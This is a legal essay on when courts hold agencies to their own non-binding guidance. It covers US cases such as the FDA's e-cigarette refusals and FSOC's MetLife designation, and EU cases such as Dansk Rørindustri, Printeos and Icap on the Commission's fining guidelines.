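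A company may show that an agency ignored a clear statement in its guidance and still lose, if the agency can persuade a court that the statement would have made no difference to the decision. The agency should find this harder when it has to weigh many factors about one company than when it has already refused hundreds of similar applicants for the same reason.

### Does informal guidance count as a position?

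In a footnote, the Supreme Court left open whether inconsistency review applies when an agency departs from non-binding guidance. The Court assumed that it does because both sides had assumed so. It explained that it had traditionally applied the doctrine to positions taken in more formal settings. It treated the deportation memorandum in *Regents* as a special case because that memorandum had set up a standardized review process that resembled individual adjudication.

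An agency could now argue that its guidance was never a position it could depart from. The footnote gives this argument some support, but *Encino* counts against it. The Labor Department had put its earlier view of service advisors in an opinion letter and a staff handbook, both less formal than much published guidance, and the Court still required a proper explanation. It would also be odd if an agency had to consider people's reliance on a memorandum before withdrawing it, as in *Regents*, but could ignore it while it was in force. Guidance that sets out how an agency will decide individual cases, such as designation guidance, is at least fairly close to what the Court accepted in *Regents*.

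*White Lion* does not mention *Accardi*, and it leaves the law on binding procedural rules unchanged. The FDA had called the marketing plans critical in a proposed rule, which had no legal force, and it adopted the final rule only in October 2021, after refusing these applications. Its failure to read the plans therefore resembles an *Accardi* breach only superficially, even though it had led companies to expect that it would read them.

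### The same standard in two appeals courts

Two appeals courts have since applied *White Lion* to the same FDA standard. The Ninth Circuit's *Drip More LLC v. FDA* (2026) concerned 64 products sold under the Candy King brand, which the FDA had refused in October 2021. The company argued that the FDA should have considered its marketing plan, retailer contracts and sales data, but it did not claim to have compared its flavors with tobacco flavors. The court followed *White Lion* and upheld the refusal. It also held that any error in ignoring the marketing plan was harmless, a question the Supreme Court had left unresolved for Triton and Vapetasia.

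Nine days later, in *NicQuid, L.L.C. v. FDA* (2026), the Fifth Circuit reached the opposite result on a different ground. It accepted that *White Lion* ruled out the claim of an unlawful change for fruit, candy and dessert flavors, but it set aside the refusals before it because, in its view, the FDA had created a legislative rule without notice and comment. The Supreme Court had expressly declined to consider that argument in *White Lion*.

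The Fifth Circuit applied the binding-norm test, which asks whether a policy leaves officials free to decide otherwise, whatever the agency calls it. The court concluded that the FDA's policy did not. The FDA had worked out its approach in internal memoranda before applying it, and it had issued more than a million refusals while authorizing only 45 e-cigarette products of any kind. The FDA replied that agencies may develop standards case by case and that it had assessed NicQuid's application individually. The court doubted that so many applications could have had materially identical facts. The Ninth Circuit had held in *Drip More* that the FDA did not need notice and comment, so the two courts now disagree.

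NicQuid had also sold menthol products, for which it might have had a stronger claim that the FDA had changed position. The FDA had written that it would address menthol separately because it raised "unique considerations", but in 2022 it decided to require the same evidence as for other flavors. The Fifth Circuit did not need to decide whether this was an unlawful change. The wording might still have helped the FDA, which had promised to consider menthol separately but not to apply an easier standard.

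Under the two doctrines, the FDA's loose public guidance protected it in *White Lion*, but the rigid standard it later applied counted against it in *NicQuid*. At least in the Fifth Circuit, an agency that writes loose guidance also needs to exercise real discretion when it decides cases.

### When an official gets the law wrong

Inconsistency review requires an agency to explain the inconsistency, but it does not entitle anyone to the result the agency led them to expect. Private law sometimes goes further. A rule called estoppel stops a person from going back on a statement after someone else has reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss. US courts very rarely apply estoppel to the federal government.

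In the leading case, the Merrill brothers, who grew wheat in Idaho, applied in 1945 for insurance from the Federal Crop Insurance Corporation, a government body. They told its local agents that most of their 460 acres was spring wheat reseeded on land where they had earlier planted winter wheat. The agents said the whole crop was insurable. But the Corporation's regulations excluded reseeded wheat of this kind, so when drought destroyed most of the crop, it refused to pay for the reseeded wheat.

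The Supreme Court ruled for the Corporation by five votes to four in *Federal Crop Insurance Corp. v. Merrill* (1947). Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that anyone who deals with the government takes the risk that an official has exceeded his authority. Publication in the Federal Register made the regulations binding on the brothers, whether or not they had read them. Justice Robert Jackson, dissenting, thought it absurd to expect farmers to study the Federal Register and unfair that only the citizen should suffer for the agents' mistake.

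Charles Richmond, a retired Navy welder receiving a disability pension, asked Navy personnel staff how much he could earn without losing it. They gave him an outdated rule. Relying on it, he earned too much and lost six months of payments, worth $3,993. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution allows payments from the Treasury only as Congress has authorized, so an official's mistake could not entitle him to money the statute denied him. Justice Anthony Kennedy left open whether estoppel could ever apply against the government, but noted that the Court had reversed every such finding it had reviewed. He also feared that agencies would give the public less information if their mistakes could cost them money.

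The Merrills and Richmond relied on statements that contradicted a regulation or a statute, as did Hansen in the Social Security case. Guidance on how an agency will use its discretion is usually different, because both the old and new policies may be lawful. A court can then ask the agency to justify the change without ordering it to break the law. US courts will generally let an agency correct guidance that misstated the law, although EU law protects some expectations that official assurances create.

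A company that acted on an agency's old position may still have a defense against punishment for what it did before the agency changed it. In 2009, the Supreme Court upheld the FCC's change of policy in its dispute with Fox as adequately reasoned. When the dispute returned to the Court in 2012, the broadcasters won because the FCC had not given them fair notice before the broadcasts that a fleeting expletive could break the rules.

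## How did a court use FSOC's guidance to strike down MetLife's designation?

The Dodd-Frank Act lets FSOC designate a company if serious financial distress at the company could threaten US financial stability, or if the nature, size or interconnectedness of its activities could do so whether or not it is in distress. FSOC designated MetLife only on the first ground.

Collyer first rejected MetLife's argument that it fell outside the Act because so much of its business was abroad. FSOC therefore had the power to designate MetLife. But applying the Supreme Court's test from *Fox*, she found that FSOC had departed from its 2012 guidance in two respects without admitting it: on MetLife's vulnerability to distress, and on how much damage that distress would have to cause.

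### What FSOC wrote in 2012

The Act lists ten factors that FSOC must consider, such as how much a company borrows, how it deals with other large financial firms and how far other regulators already supervise it. FSOC's *Authority To Require Supervision and Regulation of Certain Nonbank Financial Companies* (2012) sorted these factors into six categories and explained what each was for.

Size, interconnectedness and substitutability (how easily other firms could take over the company's services) concerned the impact of the company's distress on the wider economy. FSOC wrote that the other three categories, which were leverage, liquidity risk and maturity mismatch, and existing regulatory scrutiny, "seek to assess the vulnerability ...". Leverage is how much a company borrows relative to its own capital. A company has a maturity mismatch if, for example, its debts fall due before its investments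 do, which can leave it short of cash. FSOC added that companies with high leverage, high liquidity risk and little supervision "are more likely to be more vulnerable".

FSOC also defined some terms that the Act had left open. It took "material financial distress" to mean imminent danger of insolvency or default. FSOC said a threat to financial stability would exist if financial markets or lending would be impaired severely enough "to inflict significant damage on the broader economy".

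The guidance then described three ways one company's distress could spread. Creditors and trading partners could lose money the company owed them, which FSOC called the exposure channel. Exposure counted only if it was large enough to "materially impair" those firms. The company might also have to sell assets quickly, pushing down prices for everyone holding similar assets. Finally, it could stop providing a service that nobody else could readily supply.

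Some commenters had asked FSOC to quantify distress and threats to stability. FSOC declined because it thought each company might threaten stability in its own way. It did set figures for an initial screening. A company advanced to closer review if it had at least $50 billion in assets and met one of five other thresholds, such as $20 billion of debt. FSOC warned that its final decisions would not follow a formula.

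### Did the guidance promise to assess vulnerability?

In its public explanation of the designation, *Basis for the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Final Determination Regarding MetLife, Inc* (2014), FSOC said it had not concluded that MetLife was likely to experience distress. It had assumed distress, during a period of general stress in the industry and a weak economy, and asked what could follow. In the longer explanation it gave MetLife, FSOC wrote that all six categories in its guidance served to assess the effects of distress. Collyer found that reading plainly inconsistent with the guidance.

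FSOC set out its fullest defense on appeal. Its *Brief for Appellant* (2016) argued that the Council had never promised to estimate the likelihood of distress. The Act told FSOC to consider the risks that companies may pose "in the event of" their distress or failure. The brief added that financial crises are hard to predict, as the sudden collapse of the insurer AIG had shown in 2008. Where FSOC had committed itself to a particular analysis, such as reviewing a company's competitors, it had used the word "will", and it had written no such sentence about likelihood.

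The lawyers also argued that the categories overlap. A company with high leverage is more likely to fail, and its failure does more harm because it owes more to others. FSOC had also examined all three vulnerability categories in detail and found, for example, that MetLife's total leverage was higher than that of all but one of its peers.

MetLife's *Brief for Appellee* (2016) answers that if all six categories measured the effects of distress, FSOC would have had no reason to divide them. MetLife also pointed out that when FSOC asked state insurance regulators for information about the company, it told them it would assess vulnerability to distress.

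The guidance supports MetLife on the main point. Its passage on leverage does mention harm to other companies, as FSOC argued, but it begins with the borrower's own risk, explaining that leverage "raises the likelihood that a company will suffer losses exceeding its capital". FSOC also wrote that its screening thresholds were meant to measure both a company's susceptibility to distress and the potential for that distress to spread. A reader in 2012 would have expected FSOC to consider both.

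FSOC had a better argument about probability. These passages didn't commit it to calculate the chance that a company would fail, or to find distress likely before designating it. Collyer relied on the words "more likely to be more vulnerable", but those words only compare companies that have certain weaknesses with companies that don't. She called FSOC's distinction between vulnerability and likelihood "facile", which seems too harsh, because a regulator can assess how vulnerable a company is to a shock without estimating how likely the shock is.

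But her conclusion does not depend on that point. FSOC had already collected the facts it needed to assess vulnerability in the ordinary sense. It could have explained what MetLife's leverage and liquidity implied about its ability to withstand a shock, and how much weight it gave that assessment. Instead, it denied that the categories were meant to assess vulnerability in this sense.

### Why FSOC's other defenses failed

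At the hearing, FSOC's lawyer argued that even if the Council had changed its position, it had explained why by saying that the analysis MetLife wanted would set an "unduly high and falsely precise" standard. Collyer held that FSOC had raised this argument too late. She also found that the quoted remark came from a passage about what the Act required, which did not mention any change to FSOC's guidance. Concern about false precision might have been a good reason for the change if FSOC had openly offered it as one.

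On appeal, FSOC asked the court to defer to FSOC's reading of the guidance, as courts then often did when an agency interpreted its own regulations. This request was hard to reconcile with its argument that Collyer had been wrong to treat the guidance as a formal rule. Such deference is also harder to get since *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), in which the Supreme Court limited it to rules that are still genuinely ambiguous after a court has tried all the ordinary methods of interpretation.

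FSOC also pointed to its three earlier designations, of AIG, GE Capital and Prudential. It said that its public explanations of those decisions had never suggested that the guidance required it to assess likelihood, and that MetLife had cited them in its own submissions. MetLife replied that FSOC had not acknowledged any change of position in those decisions either, and had refused to show MetLife the confidential versions.

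Under *Fox*, an agency does not fix an unacknowledged departure by repeating it. But the earlier designations make it harder to believe that FSOC's approach surprised MetLife. Collyer wrote in a footnote that MetLife had relied on the guidance for years, including in its submissions to FSOC. That reliance is fairly modest compared with the decades of pay agreements in *Encino*. But FSOC had given no reasons for a change, so the designation failed however weak the reliance was.

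### From exposures to damage

FSOC estimated how much other firms had at stake in MetLife. The public explanation lists $16 billion of long-term debt, about $30 billion of securities lending and about $52 billion of funding-agreement-backed securities and similar obligations. (A funding agreement is in effect a loan to an insurer.) FSOC reasoned that if MetLife were in distress, the holders could lose money and their losses could spread.

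Collyer objected that FSOC had given only totals, writing that "a summary of exposures and assets is not a prediction". FSOC had not projected how large the losses would be, which institutions would have to cut back or how markets would become unstable as a result.

For example, MetLife wanted FSOC to subtract $48.7 billion from its exposure figures because the firms exposed to MetLife held collateral they could sell if it failed to pay. FSOC refused, reasoning that such sales could push down prices and hurt other owners of the same assets, so collateral reduced the danger from exposure only by increasing the danger from asset sales. Judge Collyer thought this was a reason to count the danger under asset sales, but not under exposure as well. FSOC had not quantified the impact through either exposure or asset sales.

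MetLife calculated that no bank on the international list of systemically important banks had more than $3.2 billion of exposure to it, after allowing for collateral and expected recoveries. It compared this with the $13 billion and $16.65 billion that JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America had recently paid in mortgage settlements without falling into distress. The exposure figure was MetLife's own estimate, and a bank can absorb a settlement in calm times more easily than a loss in a crisis, when other firms are losing money too. Still, FSOC had written that exposures mattered if they would materially impair other firms, so it needed to answer this evidence. MetLife complained that FSOC had ignored the comparison.

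FSOC could fairly say it had never promised to put a figure on losses, since it had refused to set such figures in 2012. The Act also requires only that distress "could" pose a threat. But FSOC had defined a threat as an impairment that *would* be severe enough to cause significant damage. Read together, the two texts most naturally mean that FSOC did not have to show that a severe impairment was probable, but did have to describe one that would cause significant damage. FSOC was inconsistent about this in its public explanation, writing in one place that the impairment "would" be severe enough and in another that it "could" be.

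A reasoned scenario with rough figures would probably have satisfied the guidance. Collyer's list of missing projections suggests that she wanted more precision, which may be unrealistic for a crisis whose causes nobody knows in advance. But FSOC had offered little beyond the totals.

The totals might have been more useful on the other statutory ground, which allows designation because of a company's activities. Collyer noted that they measured interconnectedness, which can justify designation on that ground. Roy Woodall, the independent member who cast the only vote against designating MetLife, had suggested that FSOC consider that ground. FSOC had not, so under *Chenery* the court could not uphold the designation on that basis.

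MetLife alleged another departure from the guidance, which Collyer did not rule on. The guidance defined distress as imminent danger of insolvency, but MetLife argued that FSOC had assumed something much worse, which Woodall called a "massive and total insolvency".

Collyer ruled for MetLife on FSOC's two departures from its guidance and, as a separate ground, on the council's refusal to consider costs. She denied the rest of MetLife's motion.

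### An appeal without a ruling

Treasury Secretary Jacob Lew, who chaired FSOC, complained that the court had "imposed new requirements that Congress never enacted", as JD Supra (2016) reported. FSOC appealed. After a new administration took office in 2017, FSOC and MetLife jointly asked the D.C. Circuit to dismiss the appeal, which it did on January 23, 2018, without ruling on whether Collyer was right.

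Collyer's 2016 judgment decided the case between MetLife and FSOC, but it does not bind other judges, even those on the same court, who may follow it if they find it persuasive. Federal judges have cited it in Maryland on reliance and in California on costs. In 2020, another judge in Washington contrasted it with a case in which the statute did not require the agency to consider costs in the same way.

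Courts may also disagree about how far Collyer's reasoning extends to guidance that, unlike FSOC's, has not been through notice and comment. Citing a 2015 Supreme Court decision, she thought FSOC would have had to explain a change even if its guidance had merely interpreted the Act. *White Lion* left that question open for non-binding guidance, so this part of her reasoning is less secure than it was in 2016. A company can rely on *MetLife* most confidently if the agency consulted the public on its guidance, made a definite statement in it and later denied departing from it. The judgment does not establish that every regulator of systemic risk must estimate the likelihood of harm, because Collyer based the vulnerability ruling on what FSOC itself had published.

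### How FSOC rewrote its commitments

In March 2019, FSOC adopted a rule requiring it to give the public notice and a chance to comment before amending or rescinding its designation guidance. Because this is a legislative rule, the Accardi doctrine should stop FSOC from skipping the comment period. The rule leaves FSOC free to decide what the guidance contains.

FSOC used that freedom in December 2019, when it voted unanimously to replace the 2012 guidance with an "activities-based" approach, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2020). FSOC would first work with existing regulators to deal with risky products and practices across a market, and would consider designating a company only if that did not work. It also expressly promised to assess the likelihood of distress, which MetLife had argued the 2012 guidance already required.

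In November 2023, under another administration, FSOC reversed key parts of these changes, as the law firm Davis Polk (2023) noted. In 2026 it proposed to restore most of them. FSOC's *Authority to Require Supervision and Regulation of Certain Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026) compares the 2019 and 2023 versions with the new proposal. The table adds the 2012 guidance.

| | 2012 | 2019 | 2023 | 2026 proposal |
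|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of distress | Three categories concern vulnerability, with no express promise to assess likelihood | FSOC promises to assess it | FSOC drops the promise | FSOC would assess it again |
| What counts as a threat | "Significant damage" to the broader economy | "Severe damage" to the broader economy | Events that could "substantially impair" the financial system's ability to support economic activity | "Severe damage" to the broader economy |
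| Costs and benefits | FSOC does not plan to compare them | FSOC will designate only if benefits justify costs | FSOC drops the commitment | FSOC would designate only if benefits justify costs |
| Action by other regulators | No fixed order | Comes before designation | No fixed order | Comes before designation |

The 2019 guidance tightened FSOC's commitments and would have given a designated company more to rely on in court. If FSOC had then designated a company while declining to assess its likelihood of distress, as it did with MetLife, it would have clearly contradicted that guidance. The same approach would not contradict the 2023 guidance, which FSOC adopted openly and after public consultation, as *Fox* allows. The change left open whether the Act itself requires FSOC to consider costs, a separate question on which Collyer had ruled against FSOC.

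The 2026 proposal is a little more cautious about likelihood. When weighing the benefits of designation, FSOC would examine what could cause a company's distress, but would not have to find distress reasonably likely. A company could therefore object if FSOC skipped this assessment, but not merely because the company seemed unlikely to fail. The proposal also adds a step after the preliminary evaluation, in which FSOC would identify what the company or its regulators could do to reduce the threat. FSOC would generally expect them to deal with material risks within 180 days.

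The 2026 proposal would also require FSOC to consult the public before changing its definition of a threat again. The 2019 rule on public comment covers the guidance printed as an appendix to FSOC's regulations. In 2023, FSOC put the definition in a separate document, the *Analytic Framework for Financial Stability Risk Identification, Assessment, and Response*. It consulted the public on that document and received 37 comments, but the rule did not clearly require it to. The proposal would return the definition to the appendix, where the rule would cover it.

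FSOC states in the 2026 proposal that the guidance would not be binding, except where it sets out rules of procedure. In 2012 it similarly wrote that the guidance did not impose duties on any company or alter its rights, but the court still struck down MetLife's designation.

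## When does EU law hold the Commission to its own guidelines?

In the EU, too, a text without the force of law can limit the institution that wrote it. The Court of Justice developed this principle, called self-limitation, in disputes between the Commission and its officials. In *Louwage* (1974), it held that an internal directive set out the practice the administration would follow, though it was not a rule of law that the administration always had to observe, and that departing from it without giving reasons would breach the principle of equal treatment. The Court repeated this in *Libéros* (2002), another staff case.

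In *Dansk Rørindustri and Others v Commission of the European Communities* (2005), the Court of Justice applied the principle to guidance written for companies. The Commission had fined a cartel of district heating pipe makers under guidelines it published in 1998. These guidelines started from fixed amounts based on the seriousness of the breach. For a very serious breach, the likely fine was above 20 million ecus, the euro's predecessor. The companies objected that the Commission had previously based its fines on sales of the product concerned, and that it had adopted the new method only after they had broken the law and attended their hearings.

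The lower court had dismissed the complaint about retroactivity because it considered that the guidelines were not part of the legal framework for fines. The Court of Justice rejected that premise. It reasoned that if internal measures limited what the administration could do to its staff, rules that the Commission published for outsiders had to limit it all the more. An institution that publishes such rules and announces that it will apply them "imposes a limit on the exercise of its discretion". If it then departs from them, it may breach general principles of law such as equal treatment or the protection of legitimate expectations. The Court even counted the guidelines as "law" under the ban on retroactive punishment in the European Convention on Human Rights.

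The companies still lost, because the Commission had always been free to raise fines within the statutory maximum. The Court thought that businesses with access to legal advice could have foreseen that the Commission might do so by using a new method.

### What a company has to show

A claim starts with a text in which the Commission tells outsiders how it will use a power. The text does not have to be the legal basis of the decision. In *Dansk Rørindustri*, the legal basis for the fines was a regulation, but the guidelines determined the method that the Commission "has bound itself to use" when applying that regulation.

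The Commission must also have announced that it will apply the text. Publishing the final version normally counts as such an announcement, but publishing a draft does not. Two of the pipe makers had cooperated with the investigation while the Commission's notice on leniency, which offers lower fines to companies that cooperate, was still a draft. The Court held that they could not rely on that version because it was clearly marked as a draft. The final notice did bind the Commission, which had acknowledged in it that companies would rely on it.

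Next, the company has to identify a departure from the guidelines. The exact wording matters here as much as it did for the e-cigarette makers in *White Lion*. In its leniency notice, the Commission promised to reduce a fine by a certain percentage. Some companies argued that this also protected the old way of calculating the fine, since a percentage off an unpredictable amount is worth little. The Court disagreed. The notice did not specify how the Commission would calculate the starting figure, so a new method did not depart from it.

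If the Commission departed from its guidelines, the court examines its reasons. To be compatible with equal treatment, they must explain why the Commission handled this case differently from others that the guidelines cover. The Court's wording has varied a little. In the staff cases it accepted that the administration could depart if it gave adequate reasons, whereas in *Dansk Rørindustri* it said that an institution "cannot depart" from its published rules without risking a breach of general principles. That sounds stricter, but in later cases on fines the EU courts have again examined the reasons for the departure.

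### Equal treatment and legal certainty

Equal treatment requires the Commission to treat comparable cases alike unless it has an objective reason to distinguish them. Without guidelines, a company would have to find a similar company that had fared better to show unequal treatment, and the facts of two cases seldom match closely enough. Guidelines make the comparison much easier because every company they cover can expect the same method and can ask the Commission to explain any departure from it.

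Legal certainty requires that people be able to find out in advance how the law will affect them. This principle can help even the first company to which the Commission applies a new text, which has no other company's treatment to compare with its own. It also gives the Commission a reason to change its general rules openly. In *CIRFS* (1993), the Commission had declined to investigate French aid for a polyester fibre factory, despite its announced policy on aid to the synthetic fibre industry. The Court annulled that decision, relying on legal certainty and equal treatment to hold that the Commission could not implicitly amend a general policy by deciding one case differently.

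Neither principle stops the Commission from rewriting its guidelines for the future. Unlike in American inconsistency review, an EU court is more concerned with whether the Commission can justify treating one company differently from the rest than with whether it knew it was changing position. Openly admitting the departure therefore helps the Commission less unless its reasons also address the difference in treatment.

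### A fine for an envelope maker

Printeos, a Spanish company formerly called Tompla, took part in a cartel of envelope makers from 2003 to 2008. It admitted this and settled with the Commission, which fined it €4,729,000 in December 2014.

By then the Commission had replaced its 1998 guidelines with a 2006 version, which starts from a company's sales. According to the judgment of the General Court (2016), the EU court that first hears companies' challenges, the Commission took 15 percent of Printeos's relevant annual sales of €143.3 million, multiplied that by four and a half years, and added a further 15 percent of annual sales. This comes to about €118 million.

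No fine may exceed 10 percent of a company's total turnover. The amounts for all five members of the cartel were over that ceiling because most of them sold mainly on a single market. If the Commission had simply applied the ceiling, every company would have started from the same percentage of its turnover, regardless of the size of its part in the cartel. The Commission therefore used point 37 of the guidelines, which, as quoted by the Court of Justice, allows a departure from the general method because of "the particularities of a given case" or the need for deterrence.

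The Commission reduced each company's amount, but not by the same proportion. Judging from the figures, it cut Printeos's amount by about 90 percent, to some €11.8 million, before further reductions for cooperating and settling. According to the law firm Van Bael & Bellis' *VBB on Competition Law* (2016), the reduced amounts ranged from 4.5 percent of total turnover for one company to 9.7 percent for Printeos. These percentages must describe the amounts before the reductions for cooperation, because Printeos put its 2012 turnover at about €100 million, which makes its final fine nearer 5 percent. The Commission did not explain in its decision why the proportions differed.

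The General Court annulled the fine on 13 December 2016 because, without an explanation, neither Printeos nor the court could tell whether the Commission had treated the company equally. The court rejected the Commission's arguments that Printeos had learned enough about the method during the settlement talks, that the Commission could supply the missing reasons in court, and that it owed less explanation to a company that had settled. According to Norton Rose Fulbright's *General Court judgment on European Commission’s settlement procedure*, the court also held that the duty to give reasons becomes "even more" important when the Commission departs from its own method.

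Printeos had gained from the departure, because applying point 37 brought its amount below the ceiling. It won because other companies had gained more and the Commission had not explained why. A regulator that departs from its guidelines in every company's favour therefore still has to explain how it divided the benefit among them.

### The same fine again

The Commission did not appeal. It repaid the fine on 1 February 2017 and began preparing a new decision. Printeos protested that a second decision on the same facts would punish it twice, an objection that the European Commission (2018) recorded in its summary of the new decision. The Court of Justice had largely answered this objection in a 2002 case about a PVC cartel, when it held that the Commission may adopt a second decision if a court annulled the first for a procedural fault without ruling on whether the company had broken the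 law.

On 16 June 2017 the Commission fined Printeos the same amount again, with fuller reasons (Van Bael & Bellis, *European Commission re-adopts decision against manufacturer in envelope cartel case*, 2017). Printeos went back to the General Court. At a hearing, its lawyer said the Commission still had no method, and a judge asked how the court was supposed to understand the differences without a clear explanation (MLex, *Printeos tells EU court price-fixing fine was 'total improvisation'*).

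The court nevertheless upheld the fine on 24 September 2019. But it ordered the Commission to pay the costs, criticising it for sloppy drafting, according to Boyce and McNelis (2019) in *Printeos loses EU court appeal against reimposed envelope-cartel fine*.

Printeos gained modestly from its first victory. It had paid the fine provisionally in March 2015, and the Commission returned the fine without interest because the fund in which it had invested the money had lost value. The General Court then awarded the company €184,592.95 for the period in which it had been without the money, and in *Commission v Printeos* (2021) the Court of Justice confirmed that the Commission owed interest. The outcome closely resembles *Chenery*, in which the US agency reached the same result for better reasons.

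When the Commission replaces an annulled decision, it may set a different fine. In July 2019 the General Court annulled fines of €33.7 million on the Italian group CCPL for its part in three food packaging cartels. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles, the Commission had not adequately explained the size of the reduction it gave the group for being unable to pay. The Commission adopted a new decision in 2020 and set the fine at about €9.4 million. Having to give reasons can evidently change the result, although CCPL's finances may have mattered more in this case.

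EU legislation also allows the EU courts to cancel, reduce or increase a fine themselves, rather than only annul the Commission's decision. In 2019 the General Court found that the Commission had badly explained its use of point 37 in fining Pometon, an Italian maker of steel abrasives, and lowered the fine from €6.2 million to €3.9 million. In 2021 the Court of Justice lowered it to €2.6 million after comparing Pometon with another member of the cartel.

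### A vague exception does not excuse thin reasons

Even a broadly worded exception may not protect the Commission from these defeats. Point 37 is about as broad as an exception can be, but the Commission still lost when it relied on it against Icap, a broker that had helped banks to rig interest-rate benchmarks for the Japanese yen. Icap earned nothing from trading the products concerned, so the usual method, based on sales, would have produced a trivial fine. The Commission instead invoked point 37 and imposed fines of about €15 million.

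The General Court annulled the Commission's fines on ICAP in 2017. Mondaq's *Commission must state reasons for departing from standard fining methodology* summarises the court's reasoning that the duty to explain matters more because point 37 of the fining guidelines refers only vaguely to a case's particularities and leaves the Commission broad discretion. The Court of Justice agreed in 2019 that the Commission had to give sufficient reasons for its method. Wilson and Chandran (2020), in *The ECJ’s ICAP Judgment Sends a Clear Message That Procedural Rights Matter*, read that ruling as part of a trend towards closer review. Ratliff (2020) reviews several such judgments in *Major Events and Policy Issues in EU Competition Law 2018–2019* and concludes that the Commission must say how the relevant principles bear on the case, not just give a general assurance that it took them into account.

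In *White Lion*, loose wording protected the FDA because the agency had never made a definite promise. The Commission had committed to a general method in its fining guidelines, and only the exception to it was loosely worded. Unlike the e-cigarette makers, a company in Icap's position can point to that method and ask why the Commission did not use it.

These cases all concerned fines. Because fines are punitive, the courts are especially strict in requiring the Commission to give reasons for them. A company challenging another kind of decision can rely on the same principle, but a court may accept a somewhat shorter explanation from the Commission.

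### A code of conduct on access to documents

The Commission has also lost a case over a code of conduct on public access to documents. It agreed the code with the Council in 1993, covering both institutions' documents, and adopted it by a formal decision in 1994. At the time, no legislation gave the public a general right to see the Commission's files.

The environmental charity WWF UK asked the Commission for documents about a visitor centre that Ireland planned to build with EU money at Mullaghmore, in the Burren. The Commission had investigated whether the project broke EU environmental law and decided not to take action against Ireland. It refused WWF's request, citing two exceptions in the code. One required it to withhold documents whose disclosure could harm the public interest, including in investigations. The other allowed it to withhold documents to protect the confidentiality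 of its own discussions.

In *WWF UK v Commission* (1997), the court now called the General Court annulled the refusal. It held that although the Commission had taken on these obligations voluntarily, as a matter of internal organisation, they could still give outsiders rights that the Commission had to respect. The court accepted that documents about a possible case against a Member State could fall under the mandatory exception, but said the Commission should have explained why, at least for each category of document. For the optional exception, the Commission had to weigh the applicant's interest in seeing the documents against its own interest in confidentiality.

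The code was stronger than most guidelines because it was backed by a formal decision and told applicants what they were entitled to. A company therefore cannot assume that a court would treat a page of explanations the same way. The case is more useful for rebutting the argument that the Commission may ignore commitments that no legislation obliged it to make. The US Supreme Court had rejected a similar argument in *Vitarelli*.

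### Where self-limitation stops

Guidelines cannot change legislation. In *Dansk Rørindustri*, the Court upheld the fining guidelines because they stayed within the regulation on fines. If the Commission promises something in a guideline that the legislation forbids, it must follow the legislation. A company cannot then claim the benefit on grounds of equal treatment, even if the Commission wrongly gave it to a competitor. The Court has held since at least *Williams v Court of Auditors* (1985) that nobody can rely on an unlawful act committed in favour of someone else.

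The Commission must also keep an open mind about unusual cases. *Kotnik* (2016) arose from Slovenia's 2013 bank rescue, in which the authorities cancelled the banks' shares and subordinated debt (which ranks behind ordinary debt in an insolvency). In its Banking Communication of that year, the Commission said that shareholders and subordinated creditors should generally bear losses before a bank received public money. Investors argued that the Communication had in effect forced Slovenia to expropriate them.

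The Court held that the Communication bound only the Commission. If a Member State proposed aid that met the Communication's conditions, the Commission generally had to approve it. But a Member State could also propose aid that did not meet them, and the Commission then had to examine any exceptional circumstances the state relied on and give reasons if it refused. The Commission could not, by publishing guidelines, give up the discretion the Treaty had given it.

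Someone whom the guidelines would disadvantage can use this to insist that the Commission look at what is special about the case, and the Commission can use it to argue that it must remain able to depart from the guidelines when their general terms do not fit. *Kotnik* supports the first argument more directly, since it was for the Member State to raise exceptional circumstances there, and a Member State whose aid complied with the Communication could generally expect approval. The Commission would need to give reasons of the kind it failed to give in *Icap* if it departed from the guidelines to a company's disadvantage.

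The Commission's guidelines bind the Commission but not national authorities. In *Expedia* (2012), the French competition authority had penalised an agreement between the travel company Expedia and the French railway operator SNCF. The Commission had said in a notice that it did not regard agreements between competitors as appreciably restricting competition if their combined market share was 10 percent or less. A French court asked whether a national authority could act against an agreement below that threshold, and the Court of Justice said it could. National authorities may take the notice into account but do not have to, because the Commission had limited only its own discretion. This is a large gap in ordinary competition law, where national authorities apply the same Treaty rules, but it matters less where the Commission supervises companies itself, as it does with general-purpose AI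 models.

Finally, a series of past decisions does not amount to guidelines. The pipe makers in *Dansk Rørindustri* argued that the Commission had for years fined companies by reference to their sales of the cartel's product. The Court held that traders cannot expect a situation to continue if the Commission has discretion to change it. Nor does the Commission have to give one company the same percentage reduction that it gave another for similar conduct in an earlier case. A company may still use earlier decisions to show how the Commission understood a published rule, but without the rule they give it little to enforce. (Whether an individual assurance can protect a company is a separate matter, governed by the law on legitimate expectations.)

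### A paper about priorities

The hardest texts to classify are those in which the Commission sets out which cases it means to pursue. In February 2009 it published a paper on its priorities for enforcing the rule against abuse of dominance, which forbids powerful companies from using their position to shut out competitors. For pricing conduct, such as loyalty rebates, the Commission wrote that it would normally intervene only if the conduct could hamper competitors as efficient as the dominant company. It proposed to check this by comparing prices with costs. It also wrote that the paper was not a statement of the law.

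Courts had traditionally been much stricter about loyalty rebates and had condemned some of them without any such comparison, so dominant companies had good reason to want the paper to bind the Commission. The legal scholar Nicolas Petit argued in *Rebates and Article 102 TFEU* (2015) that the Commission had a duty to apply the paper in rebate cases. His argument fits the steps in *Dansk Rørindustri* quite well, because the Commission had published the paper, addressed it to companies, and described in some detail how it would assess their conduct.

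The main objection to holding the Commission to its 2009 paper is that choosing cases is different from deciding them. A promise to concentrate on one type of conduct doesn't make other conduct lawful, just as the FDA's priorities for flavoured cartridges didn't exempt refillable devices. But the objection is incomplete, because much of the paper explains how to analyse a rebate, which goes well beyond choosing cases. A company could reasonably ask why the Commission had brought a case that its own analysis would have screened out.

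The courts have generally avoided giving the paper that much force. In *Tomra* (2012), the Court of Justice found it irrelevant to a 2006 Commission decision that predated it. In *Post Danmark II* (2015), the Court described the paper as merely setting out the Commission's approach to choosing cases, and held that it did not bind national authorities or courts. The Court added that the law did not require a comparison of prices and costs in every rebate case. Because the case came from a Danish court, it did not settle Petit's question of whether the Commission itself had to follow the paper.

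In the Intel dispute, the courts instead held the Commission to the reasoning in its own decision. In 2009 the Commission fined the chipmaker €1.06 billion, mainly over rebates to computer makers that bought most or all of their processors from it. The Commission said it did not need to test whether an equally efficient competitor could have matched the rebates, but it ran the test anyway. The General Court at first thought it unnecessary to examine Intel's criticisms of the test. In 2017 the Court of Justice disagreed, because the test had played an important role in the Commission's reasoning. The General Court then found serious errors in the test and annulled the fine in 2022, and the Court of Justice upheld that result in October 2024.

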